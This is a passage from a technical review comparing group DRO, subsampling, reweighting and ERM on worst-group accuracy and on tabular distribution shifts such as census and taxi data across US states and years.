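ERM did far better here than in the earlier experiments. DRO's lead over ERM shrank from 28 points to 1.6 on Waterbirds and from 41 points to 7 on CelebA. The most likely reason is the wider hyperparameter search, which also covered learning rate and batch size for every method, though the implementations may differ in other ways.

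Group DRO also has the highest average in the table, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three data sets it averages 81.3%, compared with 82.2% for group subsampling. Small differences on CelebA mean little, because the standard errors that Sagawa and colleagues report imply that its worst group has only about 180 test images.

On MultiNLI, DRO scored 78.0%, which is 8.4 points above the next best method and close to the original result. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for this data set. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so the network has to learn other features anyway. Group subsampling keeps just 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, and half of those contain a negation word. DRO can instead stop emphasising a group once its loss falls. However, subsampling discards an even larger share of CelebA and still works well there, so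 the loss of data cannot be the whole explanation.

### Discarding data without strong regularisation

When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularisation and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points for group DRO and 12 for group reweighting, but only 1.5 for group subsampling. This left subsampling about 7 points ahead of DRO. It was also faster, at 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39.

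For linear models, the max-margin classifier depends only on the training points closest to the boundary, so discarding examples can change it but reweighting them cannot.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data to balance the groups can lower worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. Suppose two groups on a line, one from each class, are centred at 0 and 40, and noise moves a point more than t in a given direction with probability 1/t³ for large t. If the first group has 10,000 points, the one nearest the second group's centre typically lies at about 21.5. If the second group has 100 points, the one nearest the first group's centre typically lies at about 35.4.

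The max-margin boundary is halfway between these extremes, at 28.5, which is much closer to the small group's centre. Its error is about 0.065%. Keeping only 100 points from the large group moves the boundary to about 20, where both groups have an error of 0.0125%. The discarded points contained information about the large group, but their extremes had pushed the boundary in the wrong direction.

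### Group labels in validation data

None of the methods in the table needs group labels at test time. Group DRO and the group-balancing methods need them for the training data, while ERM, class balancing and Just Train Twice do not. But Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy to choose the settings and stopping time for every method, which requires group labels on the validation set.

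Group labels mattered more in the validation set than in the training set. Selecting models by average validation accuracy instead lowered group DRO by 14.9 points to 65.6% and ERM by 15.6 points to 57.9%. ERM with group labels only in the validation set had reached 73.5%, which is higher than group DRO with group labels only in the training set. So if only one set can be labelled, it should probably be the validation set.

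Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, reduces the number of training labels needed. The method takes a network that has already learned the unwanted association and retrains only its final linear layer on a small set with groups of equal size (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*). This can work if the earlier layers have learned the relevant features. For example, a network might give evidence from the background three times the weight of evidence from the bird. In a balanced set the background carries no information about the label, so retraining can lower its weight without teaching the network what a waterbird looks like.

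Delzer and Bender tested group DRO, last-layer retraining and three methods based on explanations of a network's decisions. They used synthetic and real images, with little data and an extremely strong association that was also present in the validation set. The explanation-based methods generally did better. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds images altered just enough to change the network's decision. It was also the only one of the five that needs no group labels. An automatic tool for finding the groups struggled with complex features and very small groups.

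Tuning was also unreliable because there were so few examples from rare groups. With ten validation images from a group and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is about 13 points, so a model that is 10 points worse can easily look better. This was less of a problem in the original group DRO experiments, because their validation sets covered the rare groups better.

The study does not refute those experiments, because Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a network that was already biased, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used it throughout fine-tuning. Bender also helped to develop counterfactual knowledge distillation, so an independent team needs to confirm that method's success.

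### Mislabelled and outlying examples

DRO over a divergence ball needs no group labels in training, because the adversary can put more weight on any example with a high loss. One common version, conditional value at risk (CVaR), minimises the average of the highest losses, for instance the worst 2%. But an example may have a high loss because its label is wrong, not because it belongs to a neglected group.

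Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples:

- 10 are mislabelled and have a loss of 5
- 50 are correctly labelled but hard, with a loss of 1.5
- 940 are easy, with a loss of 0.1

Under ERM, the mislabelled examples contribute about 23% of the total loss. CVaR at 2% uses only the 20 examples with the highest losses, and the 10 mislabelled ones among them contribute 77% of the objective. The network can reduce their losses only by learning the wrong labels. The problem tends to grow during training, because the losses of correctly labelled examples fall while those of mislabelled examples stay high.

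*DORO*, a 2021 paper by Zhai and co-authors, applied DRO to large real tasks in which the test data are a subpopulation of the training data. DRO performed relatively poorly and was severely unstable, and the paper identifies sensitivity to outliers as one direct cause. It proposes a form of DRO meant to withstand both outliers and distribution shifts.

Ignoring a few of the highest losses can remove mislabelled examples, but it can also remove the rare groups that DRO is meant to protect, because the loss alone is not enough to tell them apart. In the example, dropping the top 1% removes exactly the ten mislabelled examples. If those ten were instead correctly labelled members of a rare group, the same rule would remove them.

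Group DRO is less exposed to wrong labels because it weights whole groups rather than individual examples. Even if it puts all its weight on the 56 waterbirds on land, each image counts for only 1/56 of the objective. But that is about 86 times its weight under ERM, so two or three wrong labels in such a small group can still have a large influence.

### Shifts between states, cities and years

The groups in these experiments cover shifts that somebody anticipated. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines shifts that arise when people use a model in a different place or at a later time. It uses five tables of US census and traffic records. The tasks include predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance or has moved house, and whether a taxi ride lasts more than 30 minutes.

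The study compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. The DRO methods were CVaR and χ² DRO, outlier-resistant versions of both, and group DRO. The alternatives included logistic regression, ordinary neural networks, balancing methods, and tree ensembles such as XGBoost, which add up the predictions of many decision trees.

A drop in accuracy from source to target data can come from a change in the inputs or from a change in how labels depend on them. Liu and colleagues separate the two using Cai and co-authors' method, which constructs a distribution of inputs that are common in both the source and the target, and compares the model's accuracy on these inputs under source labels and under target labels. For example, accuracy might be 82% on the source, 80% on shared inputs with source labels, 73% on shared inputs with target labels, and 72% on the target. Of the 10-point drop,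 7 points then come from the change in how labels depend on inputs and 3 from changes in the inputs.

The table shows this division for XGBoost on seven selected shifts. R² measures how well a straight line through all configurations predicts target accuracy from source accuracy, where 1 is a perfect fit. The last column shows whether Liu and colleagues found DRO competitive with the other methods.

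| Task and shift | Accuracy drop, points | Share due to label dependence | R² | DRO competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Income, California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 | No |
| Moving house, Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 | Yes |
| Insurance, Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 | No |
| Accident severity, California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 | No |
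| Insurance, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 | No |
| Income, younger → older | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 | Yes |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially by changing the proportions of two age groups. DRO was competitive in three of the seven settings, but these have little in common. They include the shifts with the largest and smallest shares due to label dependence.

Tree ensembles were competitive in six of the seven. Their accuracy dropped about as much as that of other methods, so their advantage may come simply from fitting the source data better. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) likewise concludes that improving accuracy on the source distribution is likely to improve accuracy after a shift. The R² values suggest that this advice has limits, since source accuracy barely predicts target accuracy for accident severity.

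More generally, Liu and colleagues attribute 80% of 169 large accuracy drops (over 8 points each) mainly to changes in how labels depend on inputs. However, the paper also gives 169 as the total number of source–target pairs in the seven settings, so it is unclear whether that number counts only the large drops. Elsewhere it reports that these changes account for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs and more than 60% in 70.2%. All these figures support the same broad conclusion. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study covering 7,650 shifts between US states, also supports it.

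### Changes that robust training cannot anticipate

DRO can perform poorly on a target population even when its uncertainty set contains that population, if the relationship between features and labels changes. Suppose that, among people with identical recorded features, 80% earn more than $50,000 in the source state and 30% do in the target state. Predicting a high income gives an error of 20% in the source and 70% in the target, while predicting a low income gives errors of 80% and 30%. If the uncertainty set consists of these two populations, DRO predicts a high income because its worst-case error is 70% rather than 80%. ERM trained on the source makes the same prediction. A model trained on the target would predict a low income and have an error of 30% there.

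Additional information can remove this conflict. Liu and colleagues suspected that language explained part of the difference between California and Puerto Rico, so they added a measure of English proficiency to the inputs. XGBoost's accuracy drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota, so choosing it required knowing about the target. In another trial, 250 labelled examples helped more when they came from the part of the Puerto Rican population where the two models' predictions differed most than when they were chosen at random. Liu and colleagues present both trials as illustrations rather than rigorous tests.

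Zeng and colleagues also found that a few labelled examples from the target distribution can help. They wrote each census record as sentences, used a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. On the insurance task, further training on 32 labelled target examples raised the F1 score, an accuracy measure that balances both classes, by 5.4 points across the 500 shifts where the relationship between features and label changed most. The average gain across all 2,550 shifts for that task was 1.2 points.

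### The uncertainty set, the tuning and the optimiser

DRO's mixed results on tabular data are not by themselves evidence against minimising the worst case. Liu and colleagues used DRO to train a neural network but used XGBoost for the balancing methods, so comparing DRO with a tree ensemble changes the model as well as the objective. In the August 2025 revision of their paper, which covers 8 data sets, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations, robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the tuning affected performance more than the uncertainty set or its radius.

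DRO is also hard to tune without target data. Its income predictions for Puerto Rico improved notably when Liu and colleagues chose its settings on target data. Tree ensembles tuned this way also improved, so some of the gain came from the target data rather than from DRO.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already raised this problem for models that must work in unseen domains when they published the DomainBed benchmark in 2021. Delzer and Bender list DomainBed among several independent benchmarks in which ERM sometimes matched or exceeded specialised methods. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues cite it when they call tuning with little group information an open problem.

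Measuring the worst-case loss over the uncertainty set as well as the target loss helps narrow down the cause of a poor DRO result. If DRO's worst-case loss on the training data is no lower than ERM's, the optimiser has failed or the two objectives have the same solution. If DRO's worst-case loss is lower than ERM's on the training data but not on fresh source data, the network has overfitted, as networks trained with group DRO did on CelebA under standard training.

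Suppose instead that DRO has a worst-case loss of 0.65 on fresh source data and a loss of 0.9 on the target. Unless sampling error explains the gap, the bound on target risk implies that the target lies outside the uncertainty set, so the set has the wrong shape or too small a radius. If the target lies inside the set but ERM has a lower loss on it, DRO has increased the target loss by protecting against other distributions. A smaller radius or a more specific set might avoid that increase, but choosing one requires knowledge of the shift.
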